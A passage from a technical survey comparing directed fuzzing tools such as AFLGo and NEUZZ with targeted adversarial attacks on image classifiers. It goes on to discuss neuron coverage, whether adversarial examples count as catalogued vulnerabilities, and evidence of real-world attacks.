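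An input's distance is the average distance of all the blocks it runs. An input that passes through blocks at distances 30, 20 and 10 has a distance of 20. If it also reached the target, which is at distance 0, the average would fall to 15. But the average can mislead. An input that reaches the target through blocks at 30, 20, 40, 20 and 10 also has a distance of 20, even though the first input never reached the target.

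AFLGo uses the distance to decide how many altered copies to make of each input. It rescales the distances so that d is 0 for the closest input in the queue and 1 for the furthest. With t for the time since the start and tₓ for a time set by the user, it multiplies AFL's usual number of copies by

2^(10 × (p − 0.5)), where p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T and T = 20^(−t/tₓ)

At the start, T is 1, so p is 0.5 for every input and AFLGo behaves like AFL. By time tₓ, the closest input gets about 27 times as many copies as AFL would make, and the furthest gets about one twenty-seventh as many. AFLGo starts slowly because the shortest route on the map may be impossible for any real input to follow, and a search that committed to it at once could get stuck.

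Like the loss for t, AFLGo's distance turns a yes-or-no goal into a number that can fall gradually. But the gradient of the loss shows which way to change every pixel, whereas the distance only helps AFLGo choose which input to alter, and the alterations are still random. In this respect AFLGo is more like SimBA or Square Attack, which also try random changes, than like projected gradient descent.

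The word "target" also means different things in the two fields. Böhme and colleagues define directed fuzzing as reaching a location, and exclude methods that force a particular value at a location the program already reaches. A targeted attack on a classifier is closer to those excluded methods. Every picture goes through the same layers to the same set of outputs, the logits, and the attacker needs those outputs to take particular values. Even with Heartbleed, an input that reached the faulty line triggered the bug only if the payload's stated length exceeded its real length.

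### How much direction helps

Böhme and colleagues tested AFLGo on ten known vulnerabilities in LibPNG, an image library, and Binutils, a set of tools for program files. They set the functions on the path to each crash as its targets. The table shows mean times over 20 runs, with failed runs counted as eight hours.

| Program | Vulnerability | AFL | AFLGo | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibPNG | 2011-2501 | 18 min | 6 min | 2.81 |
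| LibPNG | 2011-3328 | 3 h | 40 min | 4.48 |
| LibPNG | 2015-8540 | 4 min 34 s | 26 s | 10.66 |
| Binutils | 2016-4487 | 4 min | 2 min | 1.64 |
| Binutils | 2016-4488 | 17 min | 11 min | 1.53 |
| Binutils | 2016-4489 | 7 min | 3 min | 2.25 |
| Binutils | 2016-4490 | 59 s | 1 min 33 s | 0.64 |
| Binutils | 2016-4491 | 5 h 46 min | 6 h 38 min | 0.85 |
| Binutils | 2016-4492 | 16 min | 9 min | 1.92 |
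| Binutils | 2016-6131 | 7 h 19 min | 5 h 53 min | 1.24 |

AFLGo was faster on eight of the ten, but the formula for the number of copies cannot explain the largest gain. The researchers set tₓ to seven hours, so after 26 seconds the closest input would have received only about 1% more copies than under AFL, far too few to make the search eleven times faster. After 40 minutes, it would have received more than twice as many, so the formula could explain more of the gain on 2011-3328.

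The Heartbleed result has a similar weakness. AFLGo found the flaw in 19 minutes on average, while Katch, a tool based on symbolic execution, failed to find it in 24 hours. With tₓ at 20 hours, the closest input would have received only 18% more copies after 19 minutes. The test shows that fuzzing beat symbolic execution on this flaw, but it did not include ordinary AFL, so it gives little evidence about whether directing the search helped.

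Of 810 recently changed blocks of code that existing tests did not reach, AFLGo reached 223 and Katch reached 198. Both reached 139 of the same blocks, so the two techniques together reached 282. AutoAttack similarly combines different attacks on classifiers because one attack can succeed where another fails.

Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025), in *LIBAFLGO*, repeated the comparison with a modern fuzzer, LibAFL. They tested it with and without AFLGo's method on 40 combinations of a known bug and a test program, counting both preparation and fuzzing time. The directed version was significantly faster in one case and slower in six. In three of those six, the bug was found so quickly that slightly longer preparation decided the result. One OpenSSL bug took a median of 2.1 hours with direction and 9.9 hours without, while a bug in an audio library took 2.5 hours with direction and 25 minutes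 without. Newer directed fuzzers did worse than AFLGo's original method.

Modern undirected fuzzers already include shortcuts that help them reach difficult code, so directing a fuzzer toward a chosen part of the program adds less. For example, if a program compares part of the input with a certain value, LibAFL can copy that value into the input to pass the check.

This result does not apply to classifiers. An undirected fuzzer continues after its first crash and keeps covering new code, so it may eventually reach the code a tester cares about. An untargeted attack on a picture usually stops at the first wrong class, and running it longer would not steer it toward a chosen class such as "ostrich".

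### Giving a program a gradient

A fuzzer could choose its changes much better if it had a gradient, but programs rarely provide a useful one. Suppose a program takes one branch if a number in the input is above 100 and another if it is not. Raising the number from 20 to 21 does not change which branch the program takes, and neither does raising it from 98 to 99. The slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, with a jump at the threshold itself. Dongdong She and colleagues note that earlier fuzzers that applied gradient methods directly to programs tended to get stuck at such jumps.

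A classifier's label also changes abruptly, but the logits behind it change continuously, so a white-box attacker can follow their gradient. An attacker who sees only the label can't compute that gradient and has to search by trying inputs, much as a fuzzer does.

NEUZZ supplies the missing gradient by training a neural network to imitate the program. It first runs AFL for an hour, which yields about 2,000 inputs on average and a record of the edges each one reached. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict those edges from the bytes of the input. For any edge, NEUZZ can then compute how the prediction would change with each byte. It selects the bytes with the largest gradients and changes them according to

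new byte = clip(old byte ± m × sign(gradient), 0, 255), with m running from 1 to 255

The NEUZZ paper compares its method of changing inputs to the fast gradient sign method, which uses the same formula but changes every pixel by a fixed step. NEUZZ changes only a few influential bytes, much as the saliency map attack selects a few influential positions. It tries every size of change to those bytes because it has no limit on how large a change can be. NEUZZ then runs the real program on the new inputs and retrains its neural network on those that reached new edges.

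The network is a surrogate for the program, so an input that works on the network may fail on the program itself, just as an adversarial example may fail to transfer to another classifier. Dongdong She and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using a network with a program that computes 3^(a+b) and has a bug when the result is between 1 and 2. Triggering the bug requires a+b to be between 0 and about 0.63, and random changes to the inputs seldom land in that range. A network trained on results from both sides of the range can form a smooth slope across it, which the search can follow to reach the bug.

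For exact checks, NEUZZ also splits a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons and uses the gradient to locate the relevant bytes. It can then try all 256 values for one byte at a time, which takes up to 1,024 attempts instead of 4.3 billion.

In 24-hour tests, NEUZZ reached more new edges than any of five other fuzzers on all ten programs tested. On readelf, which displays the contents of program files, it reached 4,942 new edges and AFL reached 746. On zlib, a small compression library, the figures were 376 and 374, probably because little code was left to find. NEUZZ found 60 bugs in total, and AFL, the next best, found 29.

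### The dispute over NEUZZ

In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) could not reproduce this advantage. They ran NEUZZ, AFL and four other fuzzers 30 times each on 23 programs, and AFL reached more edges than NEUZZ on 20 of them. They also built an improved version, Neuzz++, which beat NEUZZ on 21 programs but usually lost to the best fuzzers that don't use a neural network.

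On LibPNG, the network in Neuzz++ predicted almost the same edges for every input and missed the rare ones. A smooth function also always differs from the program at the branches, which matter most to a fuzzer. The network had outputs only for edges that some training input had already reached, so NEUZZ could find a new edge only by accident, while targeting an old one.

She, Pei and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal* that the comparison was invalid. They said that a coding error had left NEUZZ in a slow mode while the other fuzzers ran in a fast one, that another error had made part of NEUZZ crash, and that the researchers who ran the comparison had ignored one of NEUZZ's two output folders. The table shows mean edge coverage after 24 hours for three programs in both studies. The counts are comparable only within a study.

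| Program | 2023 study: NEUZZ | 2023 study: AFL | 2024 rebuttal: NEUZZ | 2024 rebuttal: AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloaty | 12,518 | 14,220 | 5,626 | 5,092 |
| curl | 8,999 | 13,002 | 9,086 | 8,878 |
| freetype | 8,569 | 10,722 | 8,267 | 6,157 |

If the alleged errors are real, the 2023 figures for NEUZZ are invalid. But the rebuttal covers only four programs, with five runs each, and compares NEUZZ with AFL instead of the stronger AFL++. It also does not refute the objection about new edges, since the original description of NEUZZ confirms that the network considers only edges that training inputs have reached.

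The rebuttal adds that the network learns well only if the training inputs differ by just a few bytes. The 2023 study used several different seeds, which may explain the poor predictions. But this requirement also means that NEUZZ depends on a narrow kind of training data. A white-box attack on a classifier avoids these difficulties because it gets its gradient from the classifier itself, not from an imitation.

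### Bringing coverage to neural networks

Other researchers have adapted software testing methods to neural networks. Ordinary code coverage is useless there because the same few operations process every picture, and what the network does with it depends on the weights. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input ran all of the code in most of the systems they tested.

They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens this to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run.

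The testing tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It follows the gradient to change the input, aiming both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new input, and the changes can be larger than in an ordinary adversarial example. In one case, DeepXplore slightly darkened a picture of a road, and a driving network that had correctly turned left turned right instead, into the guard rail.

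This oracle misses errors that all the networks share, and a disagreement alone doesn't reveal which network is wrong. It also makes DeepXplore an untargeted search, because any disagreement counts.

DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second for each network. Its inputs had 33.2% higher neuron coverage than the same number of adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues considered the low coverage of adversarial examples a serious weakness and compared it to testing a program without running much of its code.

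Odena and Goodfellow's *TensorFuzz* (2018) is closer to AFL. It mutates inputs at random and keeps those whose activations are far enough from the nearest ones already recorded. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), it did better than random search at finding inputs that made a numerically unstable network produce "not a number", inputs on which a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy disagreed, and unwanted behaviour in a language model that writes one character at a time. The first two searches need no true label, because "not a number" is never a valid answer and the copy is supposed to behave like the original.

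### Does neuron coverage find errors?

Code coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. There is no such guarantee for neurons, as an example from Pei and colleagues shows. They imagine a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". The network might classify a clown as a car because the clown's nose is red. They use this example to argue for higher coverage, but separate pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

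High neuron coverage is also easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of neurons, and reports further errors after full coverage. The low coverage of DeepXplore's comparison inputs does not necessarily contradict this, because coverage depends on the network and the threshold.

Researchers responded with finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and checks whether the tests reach every section. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another, which checks whether a change in one neuron's sign can change the sign of a neuron in a neighbouring layer.

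Finer coverage measures do not solve the problem if errors are everywhere. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the small regions these measures define, while natural inputs are sparse. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the errors credited to high coverage came from the adversarial part of the search. DeepXplore's objective combines coverage with adversarial search, so its success does not show that coverage helped.

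Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested neuron coverage by adding a term for it to projected gradient descent. Increasing coverage led to fewer errors, less natural images and wrong answers concentrated on fewer classes. The added term pulled the search away from the decision boundary and provided no useful benefit.

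*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how Yan and colleagues generated examples with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided search, and then retrained networks on them. The networks did not improve in line with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than projected gradient descent.

Researchers are still working on better coverage measures. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that considers whole layers and the distribution of their outputs. But even a good coverage measure would be a poor guide for a targeted attack, because activating a new neuron may bring the picture no closer to "ostrich", and the attacker already has a number that tracks progress towards that class.

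### Ordinary bugs in machine-learning software

A classifier also depends on ordinary code that opens image files, multiplies matrices and returns the answer. This code can have the same kinds of bugs as any other program. *Summoning Demons* (2017) used AFL on open-source machine-learning software and found several new bugs, which the developers then fixed. Three received entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Such bugs can crash a system or let an attacker distort its results, in some cases more powerfully than an adversarial example could.

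A bug in a software library could also let an attacker get a bus labelled "ostrich". For example, a specially made image file might corrupt the memory that holds the classifier's answer. Fixing the bug would stop this attack on every classifier that uses the library, without changing their weights. An ordinary adversarial example would still work after the fix, because the library was already computing what the weights specify.

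Some failures involve both the network and the code. For example, rounding can leave a cross-entropy attack without a gradient. Rewriting the calculation can restore the gradient, but it doesn't change the decision boundaries or any adversarial examples beyond them.

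## Whether a targeted example is a vulnerability, and how serious

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle newly found security flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Under this definition, a vulnerability can result from design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems or changes in the environment, as well as software defects. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) apply the definition to machine learning in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*.

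### Which policy a wrong label breaks

Suppose a gate opens for any vehicle that a camera's classifier labels a school bus. An attacker who gets a van labelled "school bus" can drive in, which breaks the policy the gate enforces. An attacker who gets a bus labelled "ostrich" only keeps the bus out. If the same classifier sorts holiday photographs, neither error breaks any policy, so neither is a vulnerability.

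Whether a targeted example is a vulnerability can also change while the classifier stays the same. As Spring and colleagues point out, image classifiers had no vulnerabilities involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars to read the signs.

A policy that forbids all mistakes would be useless, because every classifier makes some. Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy could instead set an acceptable error rate. A gate that wrongly admits one van in 10,000 may be good enough while the errors are accidental. But an attacker who can cause that error on demand gets in every time, so the measured error rate no longer describes the risk.

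### The CERT/CC note on gradient descent

In March 2020, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a vulnerability note about neural networks trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC warned that an attacker with some information about the data or the model, and enough effort, can obtain "a result of the adversary's choosing". In the cases it knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

The note places the flaw in the algorithm, not in any product, so CERT/CC notified no vendors. Every component of the score in the severity table is blank, so the base score of zero means that nobody scored the flaw.

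The note's formal statement, that an attacker can find an input closer to the original than "some arbitrary ε" with an arbitrarily different label, is too loose. It is false if it covers every ε, because a small enough change to a picture moves the logits too little to overcome a margin of 4. If ε can be as large as the attacker likes, the statement is true but trivial, since the attacker could simply replace the bus with an ostrich.

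Blaming gradient descent is also questionable. Adversarial training, the main defence that CERT/CC recommends, uses gradient descent too.

### The image, the class pair, the model or the training method

The CVE list, a catalogue of vulnerabilities, usually gives two flaws separate numbers if they can be fixed independently. This rule does not clearly settle how to count targeted examples.

| What might count as one vulnerability | Closest counterpart in ordinary software | Problem |
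|---|---|---|
| One altered image | An exploit | Blocking it does not stop the attacker from making another |
| One class pair | A fault in one function | All pairs share the same weights |
| One trained model | One version of a product | Nearly every model would need an entry |
| The training method | A broken encryption algorithm | Nobody owns it or knows a secure version |

The altered image is the easiest candidate to rule out as the vulnerability. It corresponds to the short message that exploited Heartbleed, where the vulnerability was the missing check rather than the message itself.

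An attacker with a particular aim cares about a specific pair of classes, the true class and the chosen wrong one. Training can make one pair much harder to attack, but it also changes weights that affect all the other pairs. Listing vulnerabilities by pair would also take up to 999,000 entries for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes.

A trained model is the most practical unit for a vulnerability catalogue, because it has versions and usually an owner who can replace it. However, targeted examples can transfer between models. The same altered picture may fool two separately trained networks, even though the catalogue would list them separately because they have no weights in common.

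### A thought experiment with catalogue numbers

Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write VU#425163, asked what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers. They first considered a number for the training algorithm. Under the rules of the time, a flaw in a shared specification got a single number if there was no secure way to use the specification. Floating-point arithmetic, for example, has known pitfalls that programmers can avoid, so each program that fails to avoid them gets its own number. Nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent, so the rules favoured a single number for all networks trained that way. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, was a precedent.

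They then scored the flaw from 0 to 10 with CVSS, the usual scale for a vulnerability's technical severity, which assumes a reasonable worst case. Some attacks work over a network, can be automated, and need neither a login nor any action by the victim. A wrong label can also affect the larger system, and in a car it could cause a crash. Under these assumptions the score is 10.0, even if the attack reveals no private data.

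Spring and colleagues doubted that this score was sensible and suspected that the scale was at fault. The same algorithm can have many uses, so the worst case for a self-driving car would also determine the score when the algorithm is used in a photo album.

Several analysts at CERT/CC thought the flaw belonged in a list of general weaknesses instead. Nobody owns gradient descent, and attackers cannot reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE number by a deadline, and there would be no patch for this one. The paper does not resolve the disagreement.

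Assigning vulnerability numbers to trained models would at least lead to more useful advice. The paper's example is a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A security camera operator could switch to infrared, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But every known model was open to an attacker who understood its defences, so every release would have an unresolved vulnerability entry.

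CVE-2019-8760 may already fit this description. It concerns Face ID, which unlocks Apple devices by recognising the owner's face, and Apple said it had fixed the problem by improving the machine-learning models. Apple published too little to show whether the attack used an adversarial example. Unlike VU#425163, though, the case has a product, an owner, a clear policy and a repair.

### How catalogues and NIST treat these flaws

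The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid the organisations that assign numbers from deciding solely on the type of technology, and name AI as an example. They also recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix exists. These two rules make it easier to list an adversarial weakness, but three others make it harder:

- A flaw needs a security impact, such as more access for an attacker.
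- Evading detection normally does not count, unless the product claims to detect a specific pattern and fails.
- A physical attack normally does not count, unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy against it.

If a face lock opens for a stranger wearing printed glasses, the case for calling that a vulnerability under these rules would be strong, because the lock is meant to keep strangers out. The case would usually be weak for a malware detector that misses an altered file. A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify, because the rules' examples of physical attacks involve tampering with a device, and the sticker doesn't touch the car.

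NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models. In this view, a classifier that labels an altered stop sign as a speed limit is applying its weights as trained, and the application is at fault for failing to detect or limit hostile inputs. The article compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, but the application should have cleaned the query. The article's only exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training.

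The comparison is weak for cameras. An application can clean a query because programmers know how to separate commands from data. There is no equally reliable way to tell an altered picture from an ordinary one, and CERT/CC warns that preprocessing fails against an attacker who expects it. A car also cannot authenticate a road sign. NVIDIA has a stronger argument when it says that a CVE entry should help users find and fix a specific problem, because a statement that all classifiers can be fooled does not do that.

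Catalogue practice in 2025 was close to NVIDIA's position. In October, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide in which its AI working group said that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models. OpenAI (2025) can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and that the policies covered flaws in models, including adversarial examples, less consistently.

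The weakness list that the CERT/CC analysts preferred includes CWE-1039, which describes an automated recognition system that does not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to its input. Cisco reports that a later release marked it as an AI-related weakness. The entry describes a type of flaw but does not list the products that have it.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance. It lists evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, among the most widely studied and effective attacks. A company can use the taxonomy to decide what to test, but it does not number individual flaws or record a successful attack as a vulnerability.

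### Are adversarial examples features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a targeted example may show the network responding correctly to real patterns that people cannot see, rather than a fault.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure

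usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any allowed change δ can produce

Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.6. If an attacker can lower y × f(x) by at most 0.1, the feature keeps a usefulness of at least 0.5 and is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 1, the feature's usefulness falls to −0.4 and it indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards the feature equally in both cases because it does not account for attacks.

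To test whether networks really use features of the second kind, the researchers built a training set in which only those features pointed to the right answer:

1. Take a training picture and choose a target class.
2. Run a targeted attack on an ordinary network until it assigns the picture to the target.
3. Label the altered picture as the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog might carry the label "frog".
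4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
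| Altered pictures, one fixed target for each source class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, although its figures are lower. When every dog carries the label "frog", a network that relies on the visible animal will classify ordinary dogs in the test set as frogs. A network can get 43.7% right only by learning something from the perturbations that also helps it recognise real frogs.

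A targeted perturbation can therefore contain real evidence for the target class that people can't see. This would also explain why some targeted examples transfer to other networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features.

In a second experiment relevant to VU#425163, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make a training set that contained mainly robust features. Ordinary training on this set produced an accurate and fairly robust classifier. Robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the training algorithm, and a catalogue entry for gradient descent alone would omit part of the cause.

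### Nakkiran's reply

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a search can also find targeted examples without such features. The method trains ten more networks for the same task and minimises

lossₜ on the attacked network + average lossₛ on the other ten

The first term pushes the attacked network towards classifying the picture as the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks classifying it as the source class, which discourages changes that would also push them towards the target.

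Nakkiran compared this with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) on CIFAR-10, then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed target for each source class. In the table, "transfer" means that a newly trained network also output the target. For a network trained on the relabelled examples, "correct labels" is its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and "shifted labels" is how often it gave them the target for their class.

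| Budget | Search | Attack success | Transfer | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on these examples, labeled with their target classes, learned from the visible objects, so it classified ordinary dogs as frogs. Even a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples learned from both the visible objects and the perturbations, and under the L-infinity budget the visible objects had more influence.

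A toy problem shows how such bugs can arise. Each picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker moves every pixel value by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and trained a network until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the training data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

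In their response, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that both kinds of example exist. They had claimed only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability, and that fixing bugs would not remove all of it. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for the link they had drawn between transfer and features.

Later work disputes how real the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways, such as with and without labels, and attributes them to shortcuts specific to each way of training. But Naseer and colleagues did get attacks to transfer from a network trained without labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for some adversarial images more often than chance, which suggests that people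 can perceive some of the patterns.

A targeted example can be a vulnerability whichever side of this dispute is right, because the CERT/CC definition doesn't require a defect. A van that opens the gate breaks the policy whether the perturbation exploited a real feature of school buses or an accident of training. But the cause affects how well a response would work. Replacing the network with a freshly trained copy would defeat nearly all of Nakkiran's existing examples, though the attacker could search for new ones. Many feature-based examples would still work on the copy.

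### Severity depends on the class pair

Mistaking one breed of dog for another rarely harms anyone, but a car that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign may drive into a junction without stopping. Neither an untargeted success rate nor an average over random targets accounts for how much harm each error could do.

Direction matters as well, as in the earlier case of malicious files that pass as harmless.

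*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) represents these differences in a cost matrix. Each row is a source class, each column is a target class, and the entry Cₛₜ is the harm done if an attacker makes the classifier assign a picture of class s to class t. The entry is 0 if the error does not matter, and in the simplest version it is 1 for every error that does.

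Their training method uses a proven lower limit, J, on the lead that the source class keeps over the target after any change within the budget. If J is zero or more, no allowed change can put the target class ahead. Leaving out the averaging over pictures, training minimises

ordinary cross-entropy + α × log(1 + the sum over all t of Cₛₜ × exp(−Jₛₜ))

For a single target with cost 1, the logarithm is 0.13 when J is 2 and 1.31 when J is −1, so the pairs not yet protected influence training most. A pair with zero cost adds nothing. The constant α sets the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered pictures.

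The table compares this with training that protects all pairs equally. It gives the share of test pictures that have no guarantee against the errors that matter. The L-infinity budget was 0.2 for handwritten digits and 2/255 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

| Images | Errors that matter | Equal protection | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 to 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| Digits | 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
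| Digits | Any digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| Digits | 8 to any digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Digits | Odd digit to any digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Photographs | Frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Photographs | Cat to plane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| Photographs | Dog to any class | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| Photographs | Any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

Protection improved most when only a few pairs of true and wrong classes mattered. The share of images without a guarantee fell by 90% when the only pair that mattered was a 4 classified as a 9, but by only 31% when 45 of the 90 pairs mattered. Accuracy on unaltered images barely fell for digits. It rose for photographs, perhaps because the network no longer had to protect pairs that did not matter.

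These shares are upper limits on an attack's success rate. The method computes J from a simplified set of outputs that includes some the network could never produce, so a picture without a guarantee may still be safe.

The costs can also be graded. Zhang and Evans considered a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. They set the cost to the square of the difference between the digits and counted only increases, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and turning an 8 into a 9 costs 1. The average cost per picture of the unprotected errors fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

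The method works only on small networks, and the networks for photographs still misclassified between a quarter and a third of unaltered pictures. It also requires someone to know before training how harmful each kind of error would be. The maker of a stop-sign reader can estimate this, but the maker of a general-purpose classifier has no single list of uses to work from. The same difficulty raised the CVSS score for gradient descent to 10.0.

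### Attacks with glasses, stickers and sound

A targeted example can do harm outside a laboratory only if it still works after a microphone or camera records it, or if the attacker can supply the file directly. VU#425163 describes three demonstrations, and Spring and colleagues add a fourth, the T-shirt.

| System | Outcome | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Any transcription the attacker chooses | The audio clip |
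| Face recognition | Any identity the attacker chooses | Printed spectacle frames, or the photograph |
| Tesla Autopilot | The car changes lanes | Stickers on the road, in a test on a closed course |
| Two object detectors | The wearer goes undetected | The pattern on a T-shirt |

The speech and face attacks are targeted in the strict sense, because the attacker can pick the sentence or the person. The T-shirt only has to hide its wearer. The Tesla attack targets the car's action rather than a label. Later demonstrations achieved a similar effect with projected images, for instance from a drone.

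The spectacle frames are visible and can be any colour, but they cover only a small part of the picture, so they do not fit the usual limits on perturbations. The same frames must also work in many photographs and under different lighting. The task is therefore closer to finding one perturbation for a whole source class, here the attacker's own face, than to altering a single picture.

Controlling the input is a separate requirement from knowing the model. Someone wearing printed frames controls part of what the camera sees without the network's weights, but may need those weights, or a good surrogate, to design the frames. CERT/CC says that more access generally reduces the effort required, but gives no success rates for the three demonstrations.

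Summaries sometimes don't make clear that these failures occurred in researchers' tests. The OECD, describing NIST's taxonomy, lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs and cars that swerved into oncoming lanes as "real-world failures". The road tests in VU#425163 show that such a failure is physically possible, but they don't show that an attacker has caused one on a public road.

### Do real attackers use them?

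Evidence of criminal use is scarce, and the best count is old. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that, as of September 2022, only one CVE entry concerned a flaw in a machine-learning model, Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker could copy the filter by querying it repeatedly, then use the copy to find messages that would get past the original. An entry for Apple's Face ID may be a second. The report also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found only one malicious case that clearly matched an attack from the research literature. That case involved poisoned training data, so neither count includes a targeted adversarial example used by a criminal.

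Spring and colleagues put the CVE list of software vulnerabilities at about 140,000 entries in August 2020, with some 20,000 added each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the list, has since described a year of rapid growth in reports and expects AI to speed it up further. Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk, and that the exposure of each system matters more.

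A similar share for adversarial examples would mean little, because nobody agrees on what to count. Low numbers may partly reflect poor reporting. A bank whose face recognition accepts the wrong person may record a mistake and never check for a perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* adds that AI flaws attract so much attention that companies have a reason to keep quiet about them, or to avoid looking for them.

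Attackers also often have easier options. Spring and colleagues note that computer permissions tend to be all or nothing, so someone who can change an image file by 8 brightness levels can usually replace it. A burglar who controls a camera's video feed can play an old recording of an empty corridor instead of adding a subtle perturbation. Attackers need small changes mainly when a person or another program also checks the input, as when a guard watches the people who walk up to a face scanner.

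## What it shows when the search finds nothing

Suppose a tester searches for a small change that makes a classifier label a picture of a bus as an ostrich. If the search succeeds with an L2 change of 0.8, the smallest change that works is at most 0.8. If the search fails within a budget of 1, the smallest change could still be 0.3, so a failed search puts no lower limit on the distance to an error. In the earlier example with three classes, the saliency map attack would have stopped without changing anything, although class b was only 1.5 away.

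Software testing has the same limitation. A crash proves that a program has a bug, but a program that doesn't crash during a day of fuzzing may still have one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make this point about ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Engineers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a version built from neural networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested ones.

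Random tests can support a weaker claim, a limit on how often the classifier fails. If 1.5 million encounters drawn at random produced no failure, the failure rate would be below about two in a million, with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure called probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier resists a change drawn at random from a given distribution. This measure gives little information about resistance to an attacker, who does not choose changes at random. In the early experiment on handwritten digits, small changes found by a search caused far more errors than heavy random noise.

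### Defensive distillation

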